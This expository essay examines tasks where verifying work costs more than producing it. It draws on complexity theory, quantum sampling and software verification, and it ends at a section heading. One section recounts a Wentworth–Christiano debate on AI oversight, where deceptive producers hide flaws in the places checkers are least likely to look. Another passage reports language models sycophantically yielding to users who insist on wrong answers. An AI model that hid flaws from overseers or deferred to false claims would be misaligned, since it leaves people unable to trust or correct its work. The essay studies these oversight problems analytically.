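# Tasks where checking an answer costs more than producing it

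## What it means for checking to cost more than producing

Some work takes more effort to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of a diet: "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can invent a diet in ten seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Much ordinary work is easier to check than to do, as most people expect. A homeowner can see in a minute whether the painter has painted the wall. Delegation depends heavily on checking being easier, and when it isn't, the person who ordered the work must either trust the producer or pay more for the check than for the work.

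Production cost is the time, money or computation that goes into making an answer, report, program or claim. Checking cost is what it takes to reach a stated level of confidence that the product is right. The cost ratio compares them:

cost ratio = checking cost ÷ production cost

A ratio well below 1 means that checking takes much less effort than producing. When the ratio is about 1, the checker might as well do the job again. When it is above 1, the task is inverted, meaning that checking takes more effort than producing. If the bison diet took ten seconds to think up and two years to test in a trial, the ratio is about six million, counting only elapsed time.

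### What the ratio depends on

The ratio of checking effort to production effort depends on which claim about the work is being checked. Wei counts a website like Instagram among the easy cases, since engineers need years to write the code but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. It is very hard to check that the same code prevents attackers from reading other people's private messages.

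*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measures how hard answers are to check, using logic puzzles in which a list of clues settles questions such as who owns which pet. For a wrong answer such as "the Dane owns the dog", a constraint solver computed the smallest set of clues that contradicts it. There were twelve pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair shared a list of clues. One clue ruled out the wrong answer to the shallow question, while the deep question took 4, 8, 12 or 16 clues in combination. Eight language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, gave in to a user who insisted on the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations about shallow questions and 29.7% of those about deep ones. The clue count leaves out the work of finding the right clues, so it probably understates how much harder the deep questions are.

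Even after we decide which claim to check, the ratio of checking cost to production cost is undefined until we specify how much confidence is required, who or what does the checking, and whether the product was made honestly or to deceive.

Confidence comes first because checking has no natural end. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), cognitive engineer Karen Feigh says that people usually know when something they are making is done, but a checker is looking for an error that may not exist, with no hint of where it is or what kind it is. The checker can stop on reaching the stated level of confidence. Peer review seems to take little work compared with research mostly because nobody expects referees to catch everything. A referee who had to be 99% sure that a paper contained no errors would have to redo much of the research.

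Who does the checking matters at least as much. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. The author already did that reasoning while writing the script. No measurement backs this argument, and it surely fails for a specialist who has read a hundred such scripts. Checking is harder for a novice. Feigh cites a study in which AI-written reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. Effort also matters. When Yang and colleagues gave two of their models maximum reasoning, the models' rates of giving in on deep puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

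Experts, however, are expensive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the checking cost of a task as

checking cost = w(S) × t ÷ S

where S is the checker's experience, w(S) the wage that such experience commands, and t the time until the truth comes out by itself: milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches, years for a venture investment. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can foresee how things will turn out. But suppose a checker with twice the experience earns three times the wage. The check is then faster and costs half as much again. Multiplying a wage by years of waiting may look odd, since nobody pays the checker to sit through them. The economists' reason is that the checker remains answerable for the outcome all that time. It is a stylised model, useful for seeing which way the cost moves and not for predicting a bill.

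The total work of checking also grows with the number of people who check. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a position paper on scientific publishing, Ma observes that an author works out the structure of an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct that structure. If checking a paper takes one reader a fifth of the work of writing it, ten readers who check it independently do twice as much work in total as the author did.

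Deceit makes checking harder. An experienced checker knows where honest mistakes tend to occur. But someone who wants to deceive puts the flaw where the checker is least likely to look, so the checker has to examine everything.

A milder version of the problem can arise without ill will. In *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025), a reader cares about quality q but sees only a signal s = q + p, where p is polish. As long as good work also tends to be polished, s is a decent guide to q. Once AI makes polish easy for everyone, the reader can be less confident after a quick skim and has to check more or, as Cunningham expects, rely more on the author's reputation.

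### From sudoku to the essay

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Sudoku and crosswords take many trials to solve, but only a glance at the rules or clues to check. The P versus NP question in computer science is about problems like sudoku. Factoring is a more extreme case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a blog post, gives the example of two 1,000-digit primes multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

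In web research, too, checking an answer can take less work than finding it. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) counted the search-tool calls that AI models made on 100 questions from BrowseComp, a set of about 1,200 questions with hard-to-find answers. The model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one, a ratio of 0.24. On GAIA, a benchmark that needs far less searching, another model, K2, averaged 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check one, which is nearly even. When the researchers used the confidence scores from checking to choose among eight attempts on BrowseComp, GLM-4.5's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 45%, which still left more than half the answers wrong.

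For tasks in the middle of the range, checking an answer means doing the job again. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers. Some data-processing programs also belong here, because following another person's code can take as long as writing it. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) gives an office example in which an AI model pulls one number out of a badly scanned table in a PDF. To verify the number, a person must open the PDF, find the table and read the entry.

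Fact-checking an essay can be an inverted task, like the bison diet. Suppose an essay contains forty factual statements and each takes three minutes to look up, so checking them all takes two hours. If a person spent four hours writing the essay, the ratio of checking time to writing time is 0.5, and the task is not inverted. If an AI system wrote the same essay in one minute, the ratio is 120, even though the checking is the same. Ma diagnoses a similar problem in scientific publishing, where producing a plausible paper used to take so much labour that the labour served as a rough filter.

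Tasks can also become easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can check the final answer to a competition mathematics problem in a second, and with enough test cases, a computer can check a program that would be tedious to read. Someone has to write the key or the tests first, so this saves the most work when many people submit solutions to the same problem.

AI researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for a difference in quality rather than effort. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic versions of the gap, in all of which a model judges outputs better than it produces them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define it as the average quality of the answer a model picks from several of its own drafts, minus the average quality of a single draft. This gap can be positive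 even when judging takes a lot of work. Their model picks a story by comparing every pair of drafts, so eight drafts take 28 comparisons.

Asking a model whether an answer is correct is not the same as checking it. Davidson and colleagues trained models on a fact and then on a changed version of it. The models stopped producing the old answer but still confirmed both the old and new answers as correct.

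### Expensive, impossible and contested checks

A high checking cost is different from having no check at all. Yang and colleagues' test questions include some that ask for the exact value of a quantity nobody has measured, and others about contested policies and moral dilemmas. They list both kinds as having no verification, but the two kinds lack it for different reasons, which become clear if we imagine spending another million dollars on checking. For the bison diet, the money would buy a better trial and so more confidence, which makes the check expensive but possible. It wouldn't help establish the number of sparrows alive on the day Julius Caesar died, because the evidence is gone, so that check is impossible. For the question of whether a country should tax inheritance, it would buy better forecasts, but the question would remain contested because competent judges who accepted every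 forecast could still disagree. Only expensive checks make inverted tasks, because only they have a finite cost to put into the ratio.

Catalini and colleagues separate checks that are impossible from checks that exceed a budget, which they set at the most anyone would pay for safety or at the value of the task. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the work goes unchecked either way, but a cheaper method helps only when the check is possible. A single essay may contain dates, guesses about events with no surviving record and opinions on policy, so part of the checker's job is to work out which statements a check could settle.

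### Confirming, refuting and choosing what to hand in

"Every statement in this essay is true" is a universal claim, meaning a claim about every case, so a single false statement refutes it. Confirming it for the forty-statement essay means looking up all forty statements. If exactly one is false and the checker goes through them in random order, finding it takes 20.5 look-ups on average. If five are false, finding the first takes about seven. Checkers can usually reject an essay sooner the more false statements it contains, and a flawless essay takes the most look-ups to judge.

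A claim that something exists can be easier to prove than to refute. One solution proves that an equation has a solution, but showing that it has none means ruling out every possible solution, and someone who searches and finds nothing may not have looked hard enough.

Refuting a claim can also take a lot of work. Somebody has to find the counterexample first, and some refutations are long, like the ones that needed sixteen clues. Brandolini's principle, that refuting nonsense takes far more effort than producing it, is about claims that are hard to refute in these ways.

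The producer also has the advantage of choosing which answer to give. To produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes, the producer can pick two primes and multiply them. Checking whether an arbitrary 2,000-digit number is such a product may take an enormous amount of computation. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the check becomes easy. Extra information of this kind is called a certificate.

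Because the producer can choose how to do the work, a checker who is free to refuse it can insist on a version that is easy to check. For example, an employer who cannot tell whether a program is safe can send it back and ask for one so simple that its safety is obvious. This addresses much of the worry about tasks that are harder to check than to produce, as long as an acceptable simple version exists. It works less well against a deceptive producer, who will submit something that only looks simple.

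AI systems already produce more code than anyone can realistically audit, as the business school MIT Sloan notes, and the code often ships anyway. Oversight means judging whether work is acceptable and acting on that judgment. Unless checking also takes less effort, people can oversee only a shrinking share of the work they receive.

### Where the cost comes from

Several causes can together increase the time and effort needed to check one task. To verify a universal claim, the checker must rule out every exception. A checker who did not do the work must first build up the understanding that the producer gained by doing it. When few items are true, most of the checking effort goes into the false ones. When a product consists of many separate claims, the checker must look up each one. Producers who do not care whether their claims are true put no effort into getting them right, which leaves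 all of that work to the checker. Some claims can be checked only by a physical test, which cannot be sped up.

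## What complexity theory says about checking and finding

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a task needs, makes the comparison between checking and finding exact. Its basic object is the search problem, a relation R containing every pair (x, y) in which y is an acceptable answer for the input x. In factoring, for example, x is a whole number and y is one of its prime factors, so (15, 3) belongs to R and (15, 4) doesn't. Solving the problem means taking any x and returning some y such that (x, y) belongs to R, or correctly reporting that there is none. Checking means deciding whether a given pair (x, y) belongs to R.

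The theory applies only where someone can state R exactly, as in counting the ways to make a logical formula true, where trying every possibility would eventually give the answer. It doesn't cover choosing the best refrigerator for a family, because nobody can write down even a very slow computation that would determine which one is best.

Theorists measure the work of checking and finding an answer by how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. They call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far more steps than any computer could run.

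### P, NP and coNP

In *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, Goldreich (2008) names two classes of search problems. PF ("polynomial-time find") contains the problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and PC ("polynomial-time check") contains those whose answers a computer can check efficiently. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in PC is also in PF. Most theorists think some are not, partly because thousands of problems in PC have no known efficient solution despite many attempts to find one, but nobody has proved it.

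The better-known version of the question, whether P equals NP, is about yes-or-no problems. P contains those that a computer can solve efficiently. A problem is in NP if every true "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently, and no false "yes" has one. "Can this logical formula come out true?" is in NP because values that make the formula true are a short proof, which a computer can check by plugging them in. Goldreich proves that the two versions of the question have the same answer. For instance, if P equalled NP, a computer could build an answer to any problem in PC one bit at a time, testing at each step whether the bits so far are the start of an acceptable answer.

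The class coNP is defined like NP, except that every correct "no" has a short proof, rather than every correct "yes". "Is this formula true for all values of its variables?" is in coNP, because one set of values that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no". Many universal claims are of this type. If someone says that no input of up to 100 bytes crashes a program within a million steps, one crashing input refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm the crash by running the program. Nobody knows whether every true claim of this type also has a short proof, a question known as NP versus coNP.

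Sudoku and factoring, the usual examples of problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, both belong to PC. Every problem in PC has an easy check by definition, so only the claim that finding is sometimes hard needs proof. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not settle how checking compares with finding for problems outside PC.

### One answer against every answer

Goldreich warns that some problems are in PF (solvable in polynomial time) but not in PC (checkable in polynomial time), and calls them "unnatural". They can exist because a solver needs only one acceptable y for each x and can pick one that is easy to find, while a checker has to judge any y it is given.

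Peyrichou (2026), in *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, describes the same imbalance in formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. Generating some string is easy because one only has to keep applying rules. Recognising a given string requires finding out whether any sequence of rules produces it, and for the most general grammars no algorithm can always do so. Peyrichou attributes the imbalance to the fact that the recogniser must work with the string it is given, while the generator can often choose which string to produce. A generator that must produce something specific, such as a sentence with a particular meaning, loses that freedom, and its task can become as hard as recognition or harder.

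A solver can choose among answers only when more than one is acceptable. When there is only one, the checker can solve the problem and compare, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out. Checking then takes at most the work of one solution plus one comparison. Adding two 900-digit numbers is an example, and so is listing all the corners of a solid from a description of its faces. Conversely, a fast test for missing corners would give a fast way to list them all, by testing one face at a time and looking more closely wherever a corner is missing.

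This argument compares checking an answer with finding a correct one. A careless producer can make up a wrong sum in a second, but the checker still has to do the whole addition. Having many acceptable answers also does not always make checking hard. For example, there are infinitely many odd numbers, but the last digit shows whether a given number is odd.

*On defining PPT-search problems* (Goldreich, 2024) gives a more extreme example. The task is to produce a long string of bits that no program of half its length or less can print. Tossing 1,000 coins almost certainly produces one, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings and fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ programs of 500 bits or fewer, so the chance of failure is below 1 in 2⁴⁹⁹. Yet no algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary string, whether a program that short prints it, so being confident in the string depends on knowing that it came from coin tosses.

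Goldreich would mostly leave aside problems with unrecognisable solutions, proposing a "meaningfulness principle" that a search makes less sense if the searcher can't evaluate the result. In a companion paper, *On defining PPT-search problems and PPT-optimization problems*, Tell (2024) allows that such problems "may still be interesting". The principle is a reasonable way to define a class of problems for study, but it's less useful to an employer or a regulator, who often has to judge work that doesn't meet it.

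### Programs that halt

*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) describes a search problem in which the input x can be anything and the answer y must be a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops when started with no input. The solver can ignore x and print a program that stops at once. The checker has to decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

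The proof assumes that a program H can always tell correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "loops". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answered, so H is wrong about D and can't exist. Programs without input are no easier to judge, since a programmer can write the input into the program itself.

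If the checker runs the program and it stops, the checker knows that it halts. While the program is still running, the checker can't tell whether it will ever stop, and no general rule gives a time after which it is safe to stop waiting.

A check that may never end has no finite running time to put into the cost ratio, but adding a time limit gives an inverted task with a finite checking time. One example is the task of writing a program that halts within k steps, where k is a number with a hundred digits. Writing such a program is still trivial. Checking an arbitrary program by running it could take up to k steps, and the time hierarchy theorem implies that no general method of checking is efficient relative to the length of the program and the number of digits in k. This result doesn't depend on P differing from NP or on any other unproved assumption.

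Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as returning 0 for every input. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property. In the case of returning 0, for any program p one can write a program q that ignores its own input, runs p, and then returns 0. If p halts, q returns 0 for every input, and if p doesn't halt, q never returns anything. An algorithm that could check whether any program always returns 0 could therefore be used to decide whether any program halts, which Turing had proved no algorithm can do.

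Both theorems hold without unproved assumptions, but they are about programs with unlimited memory and a checker that must always answer correctly. A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle detect an endless loop by waiting for the machine to return to an earlier state. However, the wait could be impractically long, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. Allowing the checker to answer "don't know" is more useful, because neither theorem rules out a checker that judges many ordinary programs correctly and gives that answer for the rest.

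### Graphs and games

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Chandak and colleagues note that it is easy to produce two graphs that are not isomorphic, by drawing them with different numbers of lines. Checking an arbitrary pair can be much harder, because the two graphs may agree in every feature that is easy to count. A single relabelling that works proves that they are isomorphic, but proving by brute force that they are not requires ruling out every relabelling, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these for 20 points.

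Most theorists doubt that checking whether two graphs are isomorphic is NP-hard, and nobody has proved it, although Chandak and colleagues describe the check that way. If it were NP-hard, an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. In 2015 László Babai announced a method whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ, and ordinary software quickly settles most pairs of graphs that come up in practice. *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007) observes that non-isomorphism is not known to be in NP, so the producer may have no short proof to attach, although a producer who can answer random challenges can still convince a checker. The example illustrates why checking can be harder than producing, but the gap may be small.

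Game theory supplies a stronger case. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Some Nash equilibria are implausible. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each wins a pound if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will pick A by mistake, A is the better choice. The economist Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium "perfect" if each player's strategy remains a best choice under some pattern of such mistakes as they become vanishingly rare.

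Anagnostides and colleagues study perfect equilibria in games where all players receive the same payoff. If a table lists the payoffs and the number of players is fixed, a perfect equilibrium is easy to find by allowing for small slips and picking the combination of strategies with the highest payoff. But checking some other combination requires deciding whether any pattern of slips would support it, which they prove is NP-hard even with three players. No efficient check therefore exists unless P equals NP. The problem seems natural, since economists cared about perfect equilibria long before anyone asked how hard they were to check.

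### Quantum samples

In quantum random sampling, a laboratory runs a random sequence of operations, called a circuit, on n quantum bits (qubits) and reads out a string of n zeros and ones. It repeats this to collect many such samples. The circuit makes some of the 2ⁿ possible strings more likely than others, in a pattern that classical computers struggle to work out. Google's 2019 experiment took about 200 seconds to collect a million samples from 53 qubits. The most direct classical simulation must track 2⁵³ numbers, about nine quadrillion, and each additional qubit doubles that count.

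No single string is right or wrong, so experimenters score the whole batch. The usual score, the linear cross-entropy benchmark, is

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

Strings picked uniformly at random score about 0, and a perfect device running a typical random circuit scores about 1. The ideal probabilities have to come from a classical simulation, so, as *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) explains, nobody can classically check the output of a circuit too hard to simulate. For the hardest circuits, experimenters instead extrapolate the score from circuits they can still simulate.

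More computing power wouldn't fully solve the problem. Dominik Hangleiter and colleagues proved in 2019 that a checker who sees only the samples needs exponentially many of them to certify that they come from the right distribution, however powerful the checker's computer is. The score above needs far fewer samples because it measures only one feature of the distribution.

The hardness of classical simulation is still an assumption, and a stronger one than P differing from NP. All known general methods take time that grows exponentially, but better methods keep appearing. *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, a paper named after Google's chip, reported using 1,432 graphics processors to do the sampling about seven times faster than the chip had. The ratio of checking effort to sampling effort for a particular experiment can therefore fall years after the experiment is over.

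Physicists have also redesigned the task to make it checkable. One approach uses graph states, in which the qubits are linked in the pattern of a graph. Preparing such a state requires only operations that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Each of the n qubits has a test, a joint measurement on it and its neighbours, that a perfect state always passes. Combining these measurements gives 2ⁿ tests in all. If a pass counts as +1 and a failure as −1, the average over all the tests equals the fidelity, a measure of how close the state is to the intended one. A random selection of tests gives a good estimate, and the number required doesn't grow with n. Measuring the same state in other directions can yield samples that are thought to be hard for a classical computer to reproduce.

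*Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) cites a trapped-ion experiment on verifiable sampling and *Sampling Hard Circuits with Verifiably High Fidelity*, which Simon Martiel and colleagues released in July 2026. Experimenters working with graph states have posted their circuits and samples on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public platform where others can try to match them classically. These verification tests assume that the device's measurements are trustworthy and that it prepares the same state in test and sampling runs. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* also raises the concern that the structure that makes fidelity measurable may limit how hard the circuit can be to simulate classically.

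Other proposals change what the device has to produce. In 2024, Scott Aaronson and Yuxuan Zhang suggested using circuits with one output that is much more likely than the rest, so that someone who knows that output can recognise it at once. *Towards verifiable quantum advantage with random circuits* (2026) looks for measurable averages that don't all approach the same value as random circuits grow. A second laboratory could then check a result by measuring the same average and comparing the two values.

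### Wentworth, Christiano and sending work back

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting example to question a common intuition about delegation. He argued that people who have thought a lot about P versus NP come to believe that checking is generally easier than finding, when they are only entitled to believe this about problems whose answers are easy to check. Wentworth left readers to debate what this meant for AI alignment, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took up the argument.

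Christiano replied that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. Christiano thought the halting example was more about borderline cases. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and an agreed meaning of "tall", but a customer can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who wants a halting program and receives one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic can tell the producer to try again.

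In terms of search problems, Christiano's customer replaces R with a smaller relation that contains only acceptable answers, still has one for every input, and is easy to check. For example, the customer could accept only pairs of graphs with different numbers of lines, or only programs whose loops have a fixed limit on repetitions. The customer then rejects some good answers, which matters little if the producer can easily supply simpler ones that qualify. The quantum experiments show that this isn't guaranteed, because the circuits that are easy to certify may be the ones a classical computer can sample from.

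A commenter pointed out that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question need not take more work than finding it, if the producer's method is reliable. Suppose the question is whether a halting program exists, and the producer offers a program as proof. That proof may be impossible to check, but the checker can choose another proof system, in which the proof is blank and the checker runs the producer's own method to see whether it finds an answer. This doesn't help a customer who wants to run the delivered program, because the customer needs to know whether that particular program halts.

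Wentworth argued that a checker has to handle every possible input, and that an adversary will look for inputs that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it. Wentworth therefore did not accept that borderline cases were the main problem, and added that if missing an error meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers.

Christiano answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either. He argued that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not near certainty. His argument is persuasive when the same producer does many jobs. A producer who cheats fifty times, with a one-in-ten chance of detection each time, has only about a 0.5% chance of never being caught. The argument is weaker when a single undetected flaw would be a disaster, because the same check would miss that flaw nine times out of ten.

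Christiano also argued that checking is hard mainly because an attacker can hide one flaw while the defender has to search everywhere. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but confirming a real hole is usually easy once somebody points it out. Christiano expected AI systems to help with oversight by pointing out such flaws.

Every false claim in coNP has a short refutation, by definition. Complexity results on debate between two AI systems extend this idea to harder claims, but it fails for halting. If a program never halts, there may be no proof that it doesn't, because a sound proof system covering every such program would give an algorithm for the halting problem. For programs without such a proof, Christiano has to fall back on rejecting anything that isn't obviously fine.

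Easy confirmation is also of little use if nobody can find the flaw. In *The Metacomplexity Structure of Search Problems*, Ben-David and Ebtehaj (2026) study this for flaws in algorithms. Their refutation task is to take an algorithm that supposedly solves a search problem and find an input on which it gives a wrong answer or takes too long. If the original problem has an easy check, so does the refutation task, because one can run the algorithm on the proposed input for the time allowed and check the result. They prove that for every search problem with an easy check, either the problem or its refutation task is easy infinitely often, meaning that for infinitely many input lengths there is an efficient method, given a short hint that depends only on the length.

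The theorem doesn't assume that P differs from NP, and it gives some support to the hope that flaws can be found where problems are hard. The support is limited because the easy lengths may be rare and the theorem gives no way to obtain the hints. It also doesn't cover tasks like the halting one, whose answers have no easy check.

Christiano asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Wentworth also said the unreliability of jury trials suggests that jurors can fail to recognise a flaw in one side's reasoning even after the other side's lawyer has exposed it. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in areas where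 the truth eventually comes out. For example, if Alice says that a program has a vulnerability and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

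## Proving that software has no flaws

A program is secure if no input or sequence of inputs lets an outsider do something the owner forbids. One successful break-in is enough to show that a program is insecure, but proving that it is secure requires ruling out every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of.

### Why testing runs out

Even very short programs can have too many possible inputs to test them all. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) shows a function of about ten lines from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The function calculates how many numbers a range contains, such as the five in 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. Its inputs are a start, an end and a step, each typically a 64-bit whole number, so there are 2¹⁹² possible combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10⁴¹ years.

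Programmers instead write down a few inputs with the answers the program should give, and a computer reports any answers that differ. This takes little effort and catches many mistakes, but only on inputs that somebody thought to include. Choosing inputs at random doesn't fully solve this. If a billion random tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than three inputs in a billion. For the range function, that could still leave 10⁴⁹ failing inputs, and an attacker would look for them deliberately.

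Some tests check a general rule on inputs that the computer picks. Anthropic had an AI agent write such tests for over 100 popular Python packages. In NumPy, a numerical library, the agent found that a function for drawing random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers traced the negative values to a numerically unstable calculation.

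### Fuzzers and auditors

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs. A fuzzer typically starts from a few sample files, changes them at random and passes the results to the program through a short piece of code called the fuzz test. It saves any input that causes a crash, and anyone can then replay that input. Modern fuzzers also keep inputs that reach new parts of the code and change those further.

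A fuzzer can miss a flaw in code that runs only when the input meets a condition random changes almost never satisfy, such as having a correct 64-bit checksum. It also needs a sign that something has gone wrong, such as a crash, and a bank's website doesn't crash when it shows one customer another customer's balance. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

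Expert auditors can spot the bank's mistake because they know what a bank is for. They study the source code and its documentation for days or weeks, then list their findings. Audit firms usually quote for each job, so public prices are scarce, but some reports state the time spent. In 2016 two engineers from the French firm Quarkslab spent 32 person-days on VeraCrypt, a disk-encryption program, and reported eight critical flaws. They concentrated on earlier problems and on features its predecessor lacked, so they gave the older code less attention. Reading every line takes much longer. At 200 lines an hour, one auditor would need about twelve working weeks to read 100,000 lines once.

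Auditors miss many flaws even in code that many people have examined. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects after decades of expert review and millions of hours of fuzzing. AI systems can now do much of an auditor's searching. According to Anthropic, a later model listed 23,019 candidate flaws, and 90.6% of the 1,752 serious ones that people assessed were real. These findings are strong evidence that the code was insecure, but they don't show how many flaws remain.

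### Static analysis

A static analyser examines code without running it, which lets it cover every input at once. It replaces exact values with descriptions such as "x is between 0 and 10" and works out what follows from them. The user supplies the code and gets back a list of warnings.

An analyser is sound if it never misses a violation of the kind it checks for. This soundness leads to false alarms. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and a program sets y equal to x and then divides by x − y + 1. The divisor is always 1, but an analyser that tracks only each variable's range calculates that x − y is between −10 and 10, so it warns of a division by zero that can't happen.

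Better engineering can reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for these tools. For any property the theorem covers, no sound analyser can recognise every program that has it. Many commercial tools give up soundness to keep warnings manageable, so a clean report from one of them doesn't prove that the program is free of the flaws the tool looks for.

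A sound analyser can check suitable code quickly. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser from Patrick Cousot's group in Paris, was run on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which had 132,000 lines of C. It took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer to prove that the software had no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array. Checking the software for these errors took less work than writing it, if we leave out the years spent on the analyser. This was partly because the software avoided constructs that are hard to analyse and Astrée's makers had tuned it to programs of this type. The result supports Christiano's advice to insist on work that is easy to check. However, the proof covers only run-time errors, so software that steered the aircraft the wrong way could have passed.

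### What it took to prove seL4

Formal proof can cover any property that someone can state exactly. It requires a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and a mathematical description of the programming language or processor. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the resulting proof. The blog post *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists missing tools and high costs among the reasons few projects use formal proof. Older languages such as COBOL may also lack the required mathematical description.

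*seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, gives the best-known account of how much work it takes to prove software correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. It had about 8,700 lines of C and took 2.2 person-years to design, document, write and test. Proving that the C code behaves as specified for every input, a property called functional correctness, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

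The proof therefore took about nine times as much work as building the kernel. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Excluding that effort, the proof took five times as much work. Klein and colleagues expected that proving a similar kernel would take 6 person-years, still nearly three times the work of building it. These figures probably understate the work needed for ordinary C code, because the team designed seL4 with the proof in mind. The team found 16 defects in the C code through testing and another 144 through the proof.

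The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly and that the hardware behaved as described. It also assumed that the kernel's boot code, its management of the processor's caches, and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Even a kernel that meets its specification could still leak a secret to an attacker who times its operations.

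### Checking an assertion and discovering one

Much of the work on seL4 went into invariants, statements that stay true the whole time a program runs. In a program that steps through a list, an invariant might be that the current position is never past the end. The seL4 proof needed roughly 150 invariants, and someone had to think of each one before anyone could prove it.

Cousot and colleagues ask whether checking an assertion about a program is easier than discovering it. They define a verifier as a procedure that takes a program and an assertion and answers "true" or "don't know". An analyser takes only the program and returns an assertion about it. Any analyser can be used as a verifier by running it on the program and checking whether the assertion it returns implies the one in question.

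Whether a verifier can be turned into an equally powerful analyser depends on whether the list of assertions is finite. If it is, the analyser can run the verifier on every assertion and return the strongest one it proves, provided the verifier meets some reasonable conditions. With an infinite list, this can fail. Take the assertions "this program halts within n steps on input 0" for every n, plus a trivial assertion that is true of all programs. Each is easy to verify, since running the program for n steps shows whether it halts in that time, and the trivial assertion always holds. An equally powerful analyser would have to return the exact number of steps for a program that halts and the trivial assertion for one that doesn't. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

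Cousot and colleagues state their theorem for every infinite set of assertions, which is too broad. It fails when every assertion in the set is true of every program, since an analyser can then return any of them. But their step-counting example is valid, and it shows that discovering an assertion can be strictly harder than checking one.

The theorem compares two ways of examining an existing program and leaves out the work of writing it, so it isn't evidence against inverted tasks. A programmer can write a loop in a minute without stating any invariant, and the checker then has to find one as well as check it. The theorem does suggest that programmers could save checkers a lot of work by supplying invariants with the code. But it concerns what is computable at all, so it doesn't show how many hours they would save.

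### Writing down what the program should do

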